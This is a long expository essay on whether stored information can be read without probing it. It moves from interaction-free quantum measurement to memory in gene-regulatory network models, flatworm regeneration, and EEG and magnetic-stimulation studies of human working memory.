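In *Quantum Mechanical Interaction-Free Measurements* (1993), Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman proposed a test that seems to get information from an object without touching it. The object in their example is a bomb that may be live or a dud. A live bomb has a sensor that sets it off when hit by a single photon, while a dud lets photons through. Shining light on a bomb would show which kind it is, but would explode every live one.

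The test uses an interferometer. A half-silvered mirror splits a photon's wave between two routes, A and B, and a second one recombines them. After the first mirror, the photon is in the state (|A⟩ + |B⟩)/√2. The second mirror sends |A⟩ to (|D₁⟩ + |D₂⟩)/√2 and |B⟩ to (|D₁⟩ − |D₂⟩)/√2, where D₁ and D₂ are detectors. With both routes open, the two contributions at D₂ cancel, so every photon arrives at D₁.

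The experimenter now places a bomb on route B. If the bomb is a dud, D₁ still detects every photon. A live bomb explodes with probability 50%. If it doesn't explode, the photon is on route A only, and nothing cancels at D₂. Each detector therefore has a 25% chance overall of detecting the photon. A photon at D₂ proves that the bomb is live without exploding it. A photon at D₁ doesn't show whether the bomb is live, so the experimenter sends another. Repeating this process safely identifies a third of the live bombs and explodes the other two-thirds.

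If the mirrors split the wave less evenly, so that the bomb's route gets only a small share, the proportion of live bombs that survive rises towards one half. *Upper bounds on quantum query complexity inspired by the Elitzur-Vaidman bomb tester* (2014) describes a later scheme that can make the chance of an explosion arbitrarily small. In each round, the apparatus rotates the photon's state by a small angle θ, from one that misses the bomb towards one that would hit it. With a dud, the rotations add up, and after π/(2θ) rounds the photon is entirely in the second state. A live bomb acts as a measurement in every round, which either triggers it, with probability sin² θ, or returns the photon to its starting state. With 100 rounds, the total chance of an explosion is about 2.4%. This is an example of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement keeps a system from changing.

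*A Non-Causal Reconceptualization of Quantum Field Theory* (2023) reports that experimenters have since carried out such measurements without bombs. *Diffraction-Based Interaction-Free Measurements* (2019) mentions extensions to imaging and communication. Physicists disagree about the name "interaction-free". In *Are Interaction-free Measurements Interaction Free?*, Vaidman lists alternatives other physicists have preferred, including "energy exchange free", "indirect" and "seemingly interaction-free". He defends the original name and argues that many papers have misunderstood the concept. *Quantum Measurements* (2014), a guide for experimentalists, keeps the phrase in quotation marks because every measurement begins with an interaction. It accepts the phrase only in the limited sense that one photon would have set off any working bomb, and the bomb has not gone off.

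The test still probes the bomb, since its result depends on how the bomb would respond to light that the experimenter sends in. The novelty is that the probe usually causes no disturbance in the improved version. The test also doesn't get around the no-cloning theorem, because "live" and "dud" are distinguishable conditions, not an unknown superposition. The bomb needs probing only because of a stipulation, since someone could X-ray the trigger of a real bomb. In Roger Penrose's version, which Vaidman discusses in *Interaction-Free Measurements*, the only observable difference between a live bomb and a dud is that the live one explodes when a particle touches it.

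Counterfactual computation uses the same trick to try to get a computer's answer without running it. Suppose the computer blocks route B if the answer to some question is yes and leaves it open if the answer is no. A photon at D₂ then shows that the answer is yes, although a photon on route B would have been absorbed. If the answer is no, the evidence comes from a wave that has passed through the computer. Vaidman (2008), in *The Elitzur-Vaidman Interaction-Free Measurements*, cites a 2006 experiment on counterfactual computation by Kwiat and others, and his own paper on why the method cannot work for all possible outcomes. The computer also has to be in place and ready to run, so this is not a static reading of its contents.

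### Comparisons with minds

Niels Bohr thought similar limits might apply to living things. In a 1932 lecture, *Light and Life*, he argued that anyone who tried to trace the role of every atom in an animal's vital functions would kill the animal first. He also compared quantum measurement with introspection, because paying attention to a thought or feeling changes it.

Neither comparison gives a reason to think that outsiders cannot read stored content. Killing an animal stops its vital functions, but a record can survive the system that used it. Someone who takes a hard drive apart stops it from working but may still be able to read the magnetic pattern on the disk. A reader also doesn't need to know what every atom is doing, only which of the possible records is present. Introspection is first-person access, because the observer and the thing observed are parts of the same mind. Recalling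 a memory may well change it, as the section on human recall discusses, but a classical record that changes when its owner uses it can still be copied beforehand.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, tries to prove a limit on self-inspection. His argument amounts to making a table with one row and one column for each measurement a system can make. The entry in row m and column n is the outcome when measurement m inspects measurement n, so the diagonal contains the cases of self-inspection. Svozil assumes that measuring a property always changes it, and represents the change by a rule δ that turns each outcome into a different one. Applying δ to every diagonal entry gives a new list of outcomes. This list cannot be a row of the table, because it differs from each row m in column m. The system therefore cannot make the measurement that would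 produce this list.

The contradiction depends on the assumption about δ. If a reading returns "1" and leaves a 1 behind, δ sends 1 to 1 and the contradiction disappears. This happens when someone rereads a printed page or measures a photon in a basis they know to be the right one. Svozil grants that in classical physics the disturbance can be made as small as one likes, for example by coupling a very light pendulum, as the observer, to a very heavy one. He thinks quantum mechanics rules this out because a measurement must exchange at least one quantum. But an exchange with the measuring device need not change the stored bit, as non-demolition measurements show. Even if the proof succeeded, it would show only that some measurement is missing from the table, not that any particular memory is unreadable.

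The same paper also proves that a deterministic system able to carry out any computation can contain a complete description of itself, just as some computer programs print their own code. But because of the halting problem, such a description gives no general way to predict what the system will do.

In *Implementation of classical communication in a quantum world*, Chris Fields (2012) assumes that all physical systems are quantum systems. On that assumption, getting information out of words on a page or patterns of brain activity requires a quantum measurement. He concludes that someone recalling an observation is in the same position as someone reading another person's report of it. Neither can be sure that the physical parts they are now reading are the ones that somebody wrote to earlier.

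If quantum theory is universal, Fields is right that reading a page is a quantum measurement, but it doesn't follow that reading disturbs the text. A reader only has to distinguish between letters, which are effectively orthogonal states, and doesn't need the exact quantum state of the ink. *Information contents and architectural requirements of observer "ready" states* (2009) overlooks this when it infers from the no-cloning theorem that perfectly reliable memory is impossible. A memory can fail for other reasons, but preserving a letter A doesn't require cloning an arbitrary quantum state. *Quantum Coarse-Graining* (2016) takes the more usual approach of treating an observer's memory as classical, whether it is in a notebook, a hard drive or a brain.

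Fields's worry about identifying the memory is harder to dismiss. Other physicists have defined an objective property as one that many observers can discover without prior knowledge of the system. Fields replies that observers need to know which system to look at, which is why a new graduate student gets a tour of the laboratory's equipment. *The physical meaning of the holographic principle* (2022) likewise points out that an observer has to identify a memory before writing to it or reading it. This is a reason to include the memory's location in the decoder's key. The need to identify the memory affects static reading, probing and recall alike. If recalling one's own memory is like reading somebody else's report, the owner has no special advantage over an outsider.

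Quantum limits would protect a person's memories from an outside reader only if the brain stored them in non-orthogonal states. Neither Bohr's analogy nor the arguments by Svozil and Fields provide evidence that it does.

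## Gene networks and flatworms

Cells make proteins from their genes, and some of those proteins turn other genes up or down. Biologists call a set of genes linked this way a gene-regulatory network. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues have simulated many such networks and report that some can learn to associate two stimuli even though none of their connections change. An observer can see the exact value of every quantity in a simulated network and can easily copy the network, so neither poor instruments nor quantum limits prevent the observer from reading the memory. Levin asks whether, even with this access, an outsider could read the memory without stimulating the network or a model of it.

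### Conditioning a network with fixed connections

Pavlov's dogs salivated at food, but they did not salivate at a bell until he had presented the two together several times. To run the same test on a gene network, an experimenter chooses three genes: a response gene, R; an unconditioned stimulus, which changes R's activity when the experimenter activates it; and a neutral stimulus, which at first has no effect on R. The experimenter activates both stimuli together, stops activating them, lets the network settle, and then activates the neutral stimulus alone. If R now responds, the network has learned the association.

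Levin and Biswas (2022), in *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, a patent application, give the procedure for networks whose genes are either on or off. The program flips a stimulus gene, holds it there for a fixed number of steps and records R. It then releases the gene, runs the network for the same number of steps and records R again. The application defines five main kinds of memory:

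| Kind of memory | Training | Evidence of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned-stimulus memory | Unconditioned stimulus alone | R stays changed after the stimulus ends |
| Pairing memory | Both stimuli together, repeatedly | R stays changed after both stimuli end |
| Transfer memory | Unconditioned stimulus alone | The neutral stimulus now triggers R |
| Associative memory | Both stimuli together | The neutral stimulus now triggers R |
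| Consolidation memory | Both stimuli together | The neutral stimulus triggers R, but only after a delay |

An observer who knows R's usual level can detect unconditioned-stimulus and pairing memories just by looking at R, but transfer, associative and consolidation memories may leave R at its usual level until the neutral stimulus arrives.

Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (*Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, 2021) applied this approach to networks from a wide range of organisms and found several kinds of memory, including Pavlovian memory. In the conversation that Fields and colleagues recorded, Levin says his group looked for associative learning in 60 biological networks and found it fairly common there but rare in random networks.

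Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, moved to 35 published models in which activity varies continuously. They tried every assignment of the three roles, which gives 6 possibilities for a network of three components and 720 for a network of ten. They discarded assignments in which the unconditioned stimulus had no effect on R or the neutral stimulus already had one. Memory of some kind turned up in 31 of the 35 models, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four components. (The paper's discussion says that every model showed memory, which contradicts its results.)

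For comparison, the team generated 500 random networks with ten components each and similar patterns of connection. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks, which also kept their capacity for memory better when the team added or deleted connections at random. Evolution may have favoured some of these capacities. But the random networks were better at holding two associations at once. When the team trained both in parallel, about half of the random networks could retain them, compared with only two of the biological ones. When the team trained one after the other, every network lost both.

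In the 2022 study, Biswas and colleagues also tested 30 networks that had unconditioned-stimulus memory, once after ten times the usual waiting period and again after a hundred times. Twelve lost more than half of their memories over these delays. Testing itself generally did no harm, and in two cases more memories appeared afterwards. So an outsider can often probe such a network without erasing what it stores, which is impossible with Moore's machine. But a probe might act as new training, since a second association can erase the first.

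### Where the memory is

Levin says that reviewers of his group's papers kept asking where the memory was if nothing in the network's structure had changed. At least one thought that such a memory was impossible. A toy network with two quantities shows how it can work. Let r be the activity of the response gene and m the activity of a second gene that the observer may not be measuring. Let u and c equal 1 while the unconditioned and neutral stimuli are on, and 0 otherwise. With a prime again meaning "rate of change of", the rules are

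m′ = s(m + uc) − m

r′ = s(u + mc) − r

where s(x) is 1 if x is greater than ½ and 0 if it is not. The first term in each rule is production, and the second is breakdown.

Both activities start at 0. Turning on u alone raises r towards 1, and r falls back when u stops. Turning on c alone does nothing. But when u and c are both on, m rises as 1 − e⁻ᵗ and passes ½ after about 0.69 units of time. From then on m sustains its own production, so it continues to 1 even if both stimuli stop. Once they stop, r returns to 0, its value before training. If c now comes on alone, mc is close to 1 and r rises, which shows that the network has learned the association.

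Repetition can also determine whether the memory lasts. If the stimuli overlap only once, for 0.4 units, m reaches 0.33 and then decays, and the memory is lost. A second overlap of 0.4 units, after a rest of 0.2 units, raises m to 0.51, just high enough for the memory to last.

The toy's two resting states are attractors, meaning the system returns to them after small disturbances. Richard Watson, a computer scientist who studies learning in evolving networks, explains Levin's results the same way. Two genes can be related differently in different attractors, and training moves the network from one attractor to another. Biologists knew about this kind of memory before Levin's experiments. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* (2019) describes cellular memory as a signal switching a circuit to a second steady state, which persists after the signal has gone. *Stochasticity,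 Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sorek, Balaban and Loewenstein, 2013) had already modeled associative learning in single cells using genetic elements with two stable states.

In the toy model, the memory is in m. r is 0 both before and after training, and the parameters don't change. But anyone who measures m can tell a trained network from an untrained one without stimulating it.

An observer needs to know the network's rules as well as the value of m to tell what the network has learned. If the second rule were r′ = s(u + (1 − m)c) − r, an untrained network would respond to c, and the same training would abolish the response. After training, m is 1 in both versions, but c triggers the response only under the original rule.

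Combining them requires a small simulation of what the equations would do if c came on. Once someone has shown that c triggers r whenever m is above ½, reading m and comparing it with that threshold is enough to decode any network with the same rules.

Levin asks what an observer would need in order to say that one network has received a stimulus ten times and another hasn't. In the toy network, m ends up at 1 after either two pairings or two hundred. The network doesn't store the number of pairings, so neither reading its state nor probing it can recover that number.

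Memory can also take forms that are harder to read from a single measurement. In *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli*, Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues (2025) find that circuits with positive feedback, like the self-sustaining m, can hold long-term memories, but that oscillating circuits can store information in their timing even without such feedback. A gene whose activity rises and falls passes through most levels twice in each cycle, so one measurement of it may fit two different timings. An observer could tell which is right by measuring a second gene at the same moment or watching the first for a little longer.

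In *Training Ecosystems*, Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026) looked for learning in a system with only two variables, the population sizes of two species. The paper calls them predator and prey, although its equations make each suppress the other, as competitors do. The team repeatedly added prey and timed how long the prey population took to return to within 5% of its previous level. Across about 220,000 combinations of settings, recovery slowed with repetition in 30.0% and sped up in 3.2%. The rest showed no clear trend. These percentages warrant some caution, because elsewhere the paper reports 35,140 overlapping cases from only 22,176 combinations.

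In the paper's equations, a population can seem to recover from a disturbance and still carry a trace of it. If both species have growth rates of 0.6 and interaction strengths of 1, which are within the paper's range, the ratio of the two populations stays constant between disturbances and their total returns to 30. Starting from 25 prey and 5 predators, adding 5 prey and leaving them there changes the ratio from 5:1 to 6:1, and the populations settle at about 25.7 and 4.3. The prey are within 3% of their old level, which counts as recovery, but there are 14% fewer predators.

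### What Levin, Fields and Watson say about reading it

Levin asked people on Twitter who work on neural decoding a version of his question about brains. About 80% of those who replied thought a scan could eventually read everything in a brain without stimulating it. Levin doubts that passive observation would be enough even for small gene networks. He suggests there might be a measure of how much of a system's content an outsider misses by not interacting with it, and he expects it to rise steeply from gene networks to brains.

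Watson starts by saying the opposite, that someone who could read the dynamical state could read the memory. He then offers a harder example, the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with ax(1 − x). Depending on a, the sequence may settle into a cycle of two, four, eight or three values. Watson and Levin think that someone who has read a but hasn't run the map doesn't know which cycle it will produce.

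For some values of a, however, algebra gives the answer. When a is between 3 and about 3.45, one can prove that the map has a stable cycle of two values and calculate them directly. At a = 3.2 they are about 0.513 and 0.799. The algebra soon becomes unmanageable for longer cycles, and the practical way to find out what the map does is then usually to run it. The number a still determines the map's behaviour, even when there is no practical shortcut for calculating it. Watson's example also stores the content in a parameter, whereas Levin's networks store it in the state.

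Chris Fields connects Watson's point with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can work out from an arbitrary program's text what function it computes. The theorem is a weak reason to prefer probing to reading, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory, and Gold's result limits probing of those machines too.

Levin's first networks were also finite, with genes that were only on or off. Fields accepts that one could in principle list every state and every path between states, but says that the task grows exponentially. A network of 60 genes has about 10¹⁸ states, too many to list. But testing whether one gene triggers another from the network's present state requires following only one path. Ten genes give 90 ordered pairs of stimulus and response, and a computer could quickly run a copy of the network for each pair. Levin wasn't sure whether exploring paths this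 way would count as cheating, since he had ruled out stimulating a model. If it does count, the strict question remains open for any large network that has no shortcut like the toy's threshold. The looser question is easy to answer in these simulations, because the state and the rules determine every response.

Fields suggests a more practical way to read a network without probing it. If nearly all copies of some signalling protein are active, the network can draw on that supply for some time, so the protein's activity level works as a memory until the supply runs down. An observer with a plausible model of the network could measure activity levels and look for such saturated parts. Levin replies that this might show that the network had learned something without showing what, and Fields agrees that this may be so. Fields also stresses that the model has to fit the particular network, which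 he thinks would make brains difficult to read in detail because each has its own developmental history.

Later work from Levin's group offers another possible sign of learning. Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, analysed 29 biological networks with a measure of how far a system is more than the sum of its parts. The measure rose with training, in five distinct patterns. (The journal published an erratum in February 2026.) The preprint *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) reports that further stimuli can erase a network's memories, again without changing its connections, but that the increase in the measure remains. A high value might therefore show that a network was once trained, even if the memory is gone.

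Fields and Watson also argue that the meaning of a memory depends on its history. Watson says the meaning comes from the events that caused the network to behave as it does, even if an observer could predict that behavior. This is a fair objection if "meaning" includes the original event. In the toy model, m could be 1 because somebody paired the stimuli or because a chance burst of protein pushed it past ½. An observer has to know which causes are plausible before inferring one. But stimulating the network wouldn't help distinguish these two histories, because both leave it in the same state.

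Fields compares the problem with W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment about an anthropologist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean "rabbit", or perhaps "furry animal at a certain distance", and no finite number of questions will leave only one possible translation. Levin takes this as support for intervention, since the anthropologist can rule out some translations by showing the speaker other things. Interventions can do that, but Quine's conclusion applies to them as well as to reading, so no finite number of them will leave only one translation either.

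The three also discuss why a system seems to have easier access to its own memories. Levin, who describes memories as messages to a later self, suggests that a brain constantly performs small experiments on itself. Watson objects to the idea that the owner interprets a memory. If he had built a model of his own memory by observing it, he asks, where would he keep that model? In his view, the memory is already the model. The toy network fits Watson's account better, because when c comes on, m affects r directly, and nothing in the network has to work out what m means.

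This direct access depends on the network around the memory. Levin wonders what would happen if somebody moved a memory from one gene network to another. Fields compares this with a drug's side effects, which can arise when the drug puts a similar network in the wrong kind of cell into the same state, with different results. A decoder trained on one network could fail on another for the same reason.

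### Flatworms with a hidden change

Gene-network conditioning has so far appeared mainly in simulations, but flatworms offer a physical case. Each piece of a cut planarian flatworm regrows whatever is missing, so a middle piece normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. Neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals through small channels called gap junctions. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016), a review, reports that temporarily blocking these channels in *Dugesia japonica* can produce two-headed worms. When researchers cut these worms again in plain water, long after the blocking drug had left the tissue, the pieces still grew two heads.

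An observer can see that a two-headed flatworm has changed without probing it. The change is harder to detect in some treated worms, which Durant and colleagues reported in 2017 look normal but regrow two heads after some later cuts. They linked this tendency to an altered pattern of electrical voltage across the worm's cells, which a voltage-sensitive dye can show before anyone cuts the worm.

Cutting such a worm is a form of probing, and a single cut may reveal little. Suppose, for illustration, that altered worms regrow two heads a quarter of the time and untreated worms never do. Two heads would identify an altered worm, but a normal result would mean very little, because altered worms would give one three times out of four. About 6% of altered worms would still give ten normal results in a row. Though drastic, cutting doesn't necessarily erase the content, as worms that repeatedly regrow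 two heads show.

A voltage map could allow an observer to identify an altered worm without cutting it. To test this, researchers would have to fix a rule for reading the map, then apply it to new worms before cutting them. Even a perfect rule might give only the probability that a worm will regrow with two heads, because the result of a particular cut seems to be partly random. Much of this flatworm research comes from Levin's laboratory, so a test by an independent group would add considerably to the evidence.

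The map might also be a side effect of some other change that stores the content. Drugs that alter the voltage change what the worm regrows, which is a reason to think that voltage matters. The 2016 review reports that reducing the voltage difference across cell membranes can produce worms with two heads and that increasing it can produce worms with none. But drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine signalling can also have both effects, so voltage is probably one part of a larger system. An observer who records only the voltage may be like someone who reads m without knowing all the rules.

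The same treatment can also have different results. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) describes experiments on *Girardia dorotocephala*, another flatworm. After decapitation and exposure to octanol, which blocks gap junctions, genetically normal worms grew heads shaped like those of other species, and which species a head resembled was random. The head's shape is evidence that something disturbed regeneration, but the different shapes don't correspond to different instructions.

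### Whether "memory" is the right word

Samanta and colleagues define memory as a system's ability to respond differently to stimuli because of its past exposure to them. This is clear and easy to test, but broad. A bucket left out in the rain overflows sooner in the second shower than in the first, so it has a memory by this definition. The water in it would even count as stored content in this report's sense, since its level is evidence of the earlier rain.

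Habituation in gene networks can resemble fatigue. In one example from Biswas and colleagues, the response shrinks because the stimulus gene never returns to its original level, so the experimenter can't stimulate it as strongly the next time. Psychologists would want to rule out this kind of fatigue before calling a weaker response learning, commonly by checking whether a different stimulus restores the response. The team found a stimulus that did so at least some of the time in 17 of the 27 models that showed habituation, so fatigue may not explain every case.

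Associative memory better fits the term "memory" because it depends on which two stimuli occurred together, can last after they stop, and affects how the network responds when one of them returns. The evidence comes from models that Biswas and colleagues studied without the rest of the cell. Experiments on cells are needed to show whether living cells learn this way.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin applies the term "pattern memory" to flatworms and compares them with deer. If a deer injures an antler, the antlers it grows in later years can have an extra branch at the same place, even though the injured antler has fallen off. The position of the new branch shows where the injury was. A flatworm's tendency to grow two heads is like a thermostat's setting, in that it determines what the system does next. It is much weaker evidence of the worm's past than the deer's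 extra branch, because several different drugs can produce it.

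## Items held in human working memory

In the toy gene network, the response gene's activity r fell back to zero after training, while m, which an observer might not be measuring, kept the memory. Neuroscientists disagree about whether something similar happens in people. Working memory keeps information available for a few seconds, as when someone reads a door code and then types it. Suppose a volunteer has to remember the tilts of two striped patches and knows which one the experimenter will ask about first. A decoder trained on recordings of the volunteer's brain activity can often decode that tilt throughout the delay, but not the other. The volunteer still answers correctly when asked about the second tilt, so the brain must have kept it somehow.

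### Firing neurons or primed synapses

On the older account, the neurons that responded to an item keep firing after the item is gone. They excite one another while broader inhibition quiets their neighbours, so the group stays active without further input. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) notes that errors are more likely on trials where this firing is weaker. A 2021 review, *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, describes decoders that recover a remembered position throughout the delay from scans of many brain areas. If the brain holds every item this way, an outsider could decode them all from a good enough recording of the firing, without interacting with the brain.

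Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed a different store in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in the terminals where it meets other neurons and takes about a second to clear. Until then, each time the neuron fires, it releases a larger share of the terminals' transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. Firing also uses up transmitter, but the supply recovers faster than the calcium clears.

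Let u be the share of the available transmitter that a spike releases, and x the fraction of the full supply that is available. The effect of a spike on the next neuron is then proportional to ux. With illustrative numbers, t seconds after a burst of firing,

u = 0.2 + 0.6e^(−t/1.5) and x = 1 − 0.8e^(−t/0.2).

A rested synapse has u = 0.2 and x = 1, so ux is 0.2. Immediately after the burst, ux is 0.16 because the supply has run down. One second later, the supply has recovered but u is still 0.51, so a spike has about two and a half times its resting effect, even if no neuron has fired in the meantime. After five seconds, the effect is about 11% above its resting level.

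Only the neurons that responded to the item have primed synapses. If an input reaches all neurons equally, the primed group responds more strongly, and the pattern of the response shows which item the person saw. Stokes (2015), in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, argues that an observer could detect such a store by driving the network with a neutral impulse. An observer who only records electrical activity would not be able to identify the item, just as someone filming the motorised cart at zero volts could not tell which gear it is in.

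### A flash during the delay

In *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015) probed the working memory of 24 people with a visual flash, a technique now known as pinging, after sonar. Each volunteer saw a faint striped patch for a fifth of a second and later judged whether a second patch was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from it. On half the trials, the flash, a high-contrast bull's-eye, appeared about 1.2 seconds into the delay. It was identical every time, so it carried no information about the tilt.

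Electroencephalography (EEG) recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For each trial, the decoder compared the pattern of voltages across 17 electrodes at the back of the head with the average patterns for tilts similar to the remembered one and for tilts at right angles to it. If the trials' patterns were reliably closer to the average for similar tilts, the voltages contained information about the remembered tilt.

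Decoding succeeded from 68 milliseconds after the patch appeared, then fell almost to chance. It rose again after the bull's-eye, peaking at about 200 and 360 milliseconds. To check whether the volunteers were simply bringing the tilt to mind because they expected a question at that moment, the team showed the bull's-eye 60 milliseconds later on some trials than on others. The recovery in decoding shifted by about the same amount. But the volunteers had only one tilt to remember, and decoding never fell completely to chance. Wolff and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of the method, not a definitive test for silent storage.

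*Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) reported two more EEG experiments. In the first, 30 people saw two tilted patches, and a cue then told them which one they could forget. The flash made the tilt of the patch they still had to remember decodable, but not the tilt of the other. So the response to the flash reflected what people were still remembering, rather than everything they had recently seen.

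In the second experiment, 19 people had to remember both tilts and knew which one they would be asked about first. Before the flash, the decoder could track the tilt they needed first, but its performance on the other dropped to chance. After the flash, it could decode both, although the evidence for the other tilt was fairly weak (p = 0.045 for the average over the response). After the first question and a second flash, it could decode the tilt that people still needed, but decoding of the finished one was no longer statistically significant.

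Decoding strength also predicted performance. In the first experiment, people answered more accurately on trials where the flash gave a clearer reading of the cued tilt, apparently because they remembered it more precisely, not because they guessed less often. They did worse when the flash gave a clearer reading of the tilt they were supposed to forget. In the second experiment, performance was linked to decoding of whichever tilt people were attending to at the time, so this result gives less support to the claim that a silent trace of the unattended tilt guides later behaviour.

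A decoder trained on responses to the patches could not read the responses to the flash, so the flash did not replay the original perception. An observer needs a separate decoder trained on other flash responses. The flash did not seem to disturb the memory, since accuracy in a third experiment, with 20 people, did not depend on how long before the question the flash appeared. However, *Phase-dependent amplification of working memory content and performance* (2020) reports that a flash improved accuracy when it arrived at particular points in the brain's slower rhythms.

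### A magnetic pulse

Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head to induce a brief current in the brain. Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, used it while people remembered two items, each from a different category (words, faces or directions of movement). A first cue showed which item the next question would be about. After that question, a second cue selected either the same item or the other one, so people had to remember both until the second cue.

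The first of four experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. After the first cue, the decoder's evidence for the uncued item dropped to the level of a category absent from that trial. It returned if the second cue selected that item. The decoder had learned its patterns from a task with only one item, which people were presumably attending to, so it might have missed an unattended item that the brain was holding in a different pattern of activity.

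The next two experiments used EEG and trained the decoder on the two-item task. A single pulse two to three seconds after the first cue briefly made the uncued item's category decodable. This happened even when the coil was over a region that responds more strongly to another category, though the effect was smaller. After the second cue, when people no longer needed the uncued item, a pulse did not make it decodable.

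Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, point out that items people no longer needed had also been in memory longer. Based on their follow-up, they attribute the difference to people's control over what they keep, rather than to time.

The decoder in these experiments recovered only a category, such as "face", so the pulse might have revived the category without reviving the particular face. To address this, Rose and colleagues ran a fourth experiment that sometimes tested people with the uncued item itself, which they were supposed to reject. A pulse made them more likely to accept it by mistake, but only while they might still need to remember it. This is better evidence that the pulse acted on the specific item. It also shows that the pulse changed the volunteers' responses, so magnetic stimulation interferes more than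 the flash appears to.

### The signal in the 2017 recordings

Schneegans and Bays had already objected to the reasoning behind such experiments in *Restoration of fMRI Decodability Does Not Imply Latent Working Memory States* (2017). Attended and unattended items might both depend on continuous firing but compete, leaving only a weak signal for the unattended one. A decoder may miss that signal until something strengthens it. Decoding would then disappear and return just as it would with a silent store, although the neurons never stopped firing.

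In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) looked for such a signal in the published recordings from the 2017 flash experiments. They first replaced the raw voltage with alpha power, the strength of rhythms at 8 to 12 cycles per second. Using the same decoding code, they could decode the unattended tilt from alpha power during the delay before the flash, but not tilts that people had discarded.

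The team then reanalyzed the voltage, smoothing it and pooling all the trials, and the result for the unattended tilt fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). They also used half the trials to select the sessions with the best decoding early in the delay, and measured decoding on the other half. In those sessions, the unattended tilt could be decoded throughout the delay (p = 0.002) and just before the flash (p = 0.039), while discarded tilts still could not be detected.

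The original article also claimed that the flash increased decoding only in sessions that already had a continuous signal. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022), in *Correction*, withdrew that claim because the method for setting the voltages' zero level had compromised the test. The evidence for a signal before the flash did not depend on that test.

Setting the zero level is also a problem for the original finding. EEG researchers often subtract the average voltage from just before an event to remove slow drifts. If that voltage already contains information about the tilt, the subtraction removes that information, and decoding seems to begin only at the flash. When Barbosa and colleagues undid this step in the 2017 data, decoding did not visibly increase after the flash. The 2015 experiment took its zero level from before the patch appeared, so its increase is harder to dismiss,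 but it involved an attended tilt for which decoding had never quite fallen to chance.

Barbosa and colleagues suggest two ways a flash could make an existing signal easier to detect. It could make the brain's response vary less from trial to trial. If this noise falls by 30%, as in one of their simulations, and the signal is unchanged, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by 43%. Or the flash could excite all the neurons, and competition between them could then make the group already holding the item fire more strongly.

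One way to test these ideas is to measure how much the response varies. In a simulated silent store, a neutral input revived the memory on some trials but not others, which made the activity more variable. In a simulated network with continuous firing, it made the activity less variable. The flash reduced variability in the real EEG recordings, as in the simulated network with continuous firing. Trials with better decoding also varied less in the 2015 data, but not in the 2017 data. The comparison is indirect because the simulations measured variability in spike counts and the recordings measured it in scalp voltages.

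Magnetic pulses had the opposite effect and made the EEG more variable. Barbosa and colleagues accept that Rose and colleagues may therefore have revived a silent trace, but small differences in the coil's position could also explain the extra variability. They think silent traces are more likely for items that people have finished using. Neurons that have just held an item fire more synchronously before the next trial, and magnetic pulses at that point can affect behaviour on that trial.

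### Replies to the reanalysis

Alpha power also tracks where people direct their attention, so it may not measure the memory itself. A volunteer could remember a tilt by attending to where a line at that angle would end, a possibility Barbosa and colleagues raise. Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, found in 50 people that spontaneous activity during the delay reflected the memory selected for the next decision. They distinguish selecting a memory in this way from holding one for later.

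Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, used delays of one second and three seconds. Their 28 volunteers remembered two tilts and knew which one they would be asked about first. During the short delay, alpha power carried information about both tilts, though only intermittently about the tilt needed second. In the last 0.6 seconds of the long delay, it reliably tracked only the tilt needed first. People still answered about 79% of the second questions correctly after a long delay, compared with 80% after a short one. Weng and colleagues conclude that sustained alpha activity supports attention, and that the tilt needed second passes into a quiescent state.

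However, the evidence that the second tilt's signal was absent is weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no signal" over "signal" by only about 1.7 to 1 for alpha power and 2 to 1 for voltage. The difference in alpha power between the two tilts was clear, but Barbosa and colleagues would also expect a weaker signal for the unattended tilt.

In the long delay, the flash also did not reliably reveal the second tilt until that tilt became the next one people needed. Weng and colleagues attribute this to further weakening of an already small effect. But by three seconds, the calcium traces in the synaptic theory should also have largely faded, unless occasional bursts of firing renew them. The brain was evidently still holding the tilt, though neither recording nor probing detected it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that activity EEG cannot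 detect may have carried it.

*Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (Karabay, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) reports that decoding and performance both improve when the flash matches the remembered item on a task-irrelevant feature. A general reduction in noise would not obviously depend on such a match, so the result suggests that the flash acts on the network holding the item. It doesn't show that the network was silent beforehand, because a matching flash might also boost neurons that were already firing more than a non-matching flash would.

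*Neural mechanisms of learned suppression uncovered by probing the hidden attentional priority map* found evidence for both sides. When volunteers had only a memory task, the EEG continuously tracked the position they were remembering. In later sessions with a more complex task, the tracking fell to baseline, but a neutral display could reveal the hidden position.

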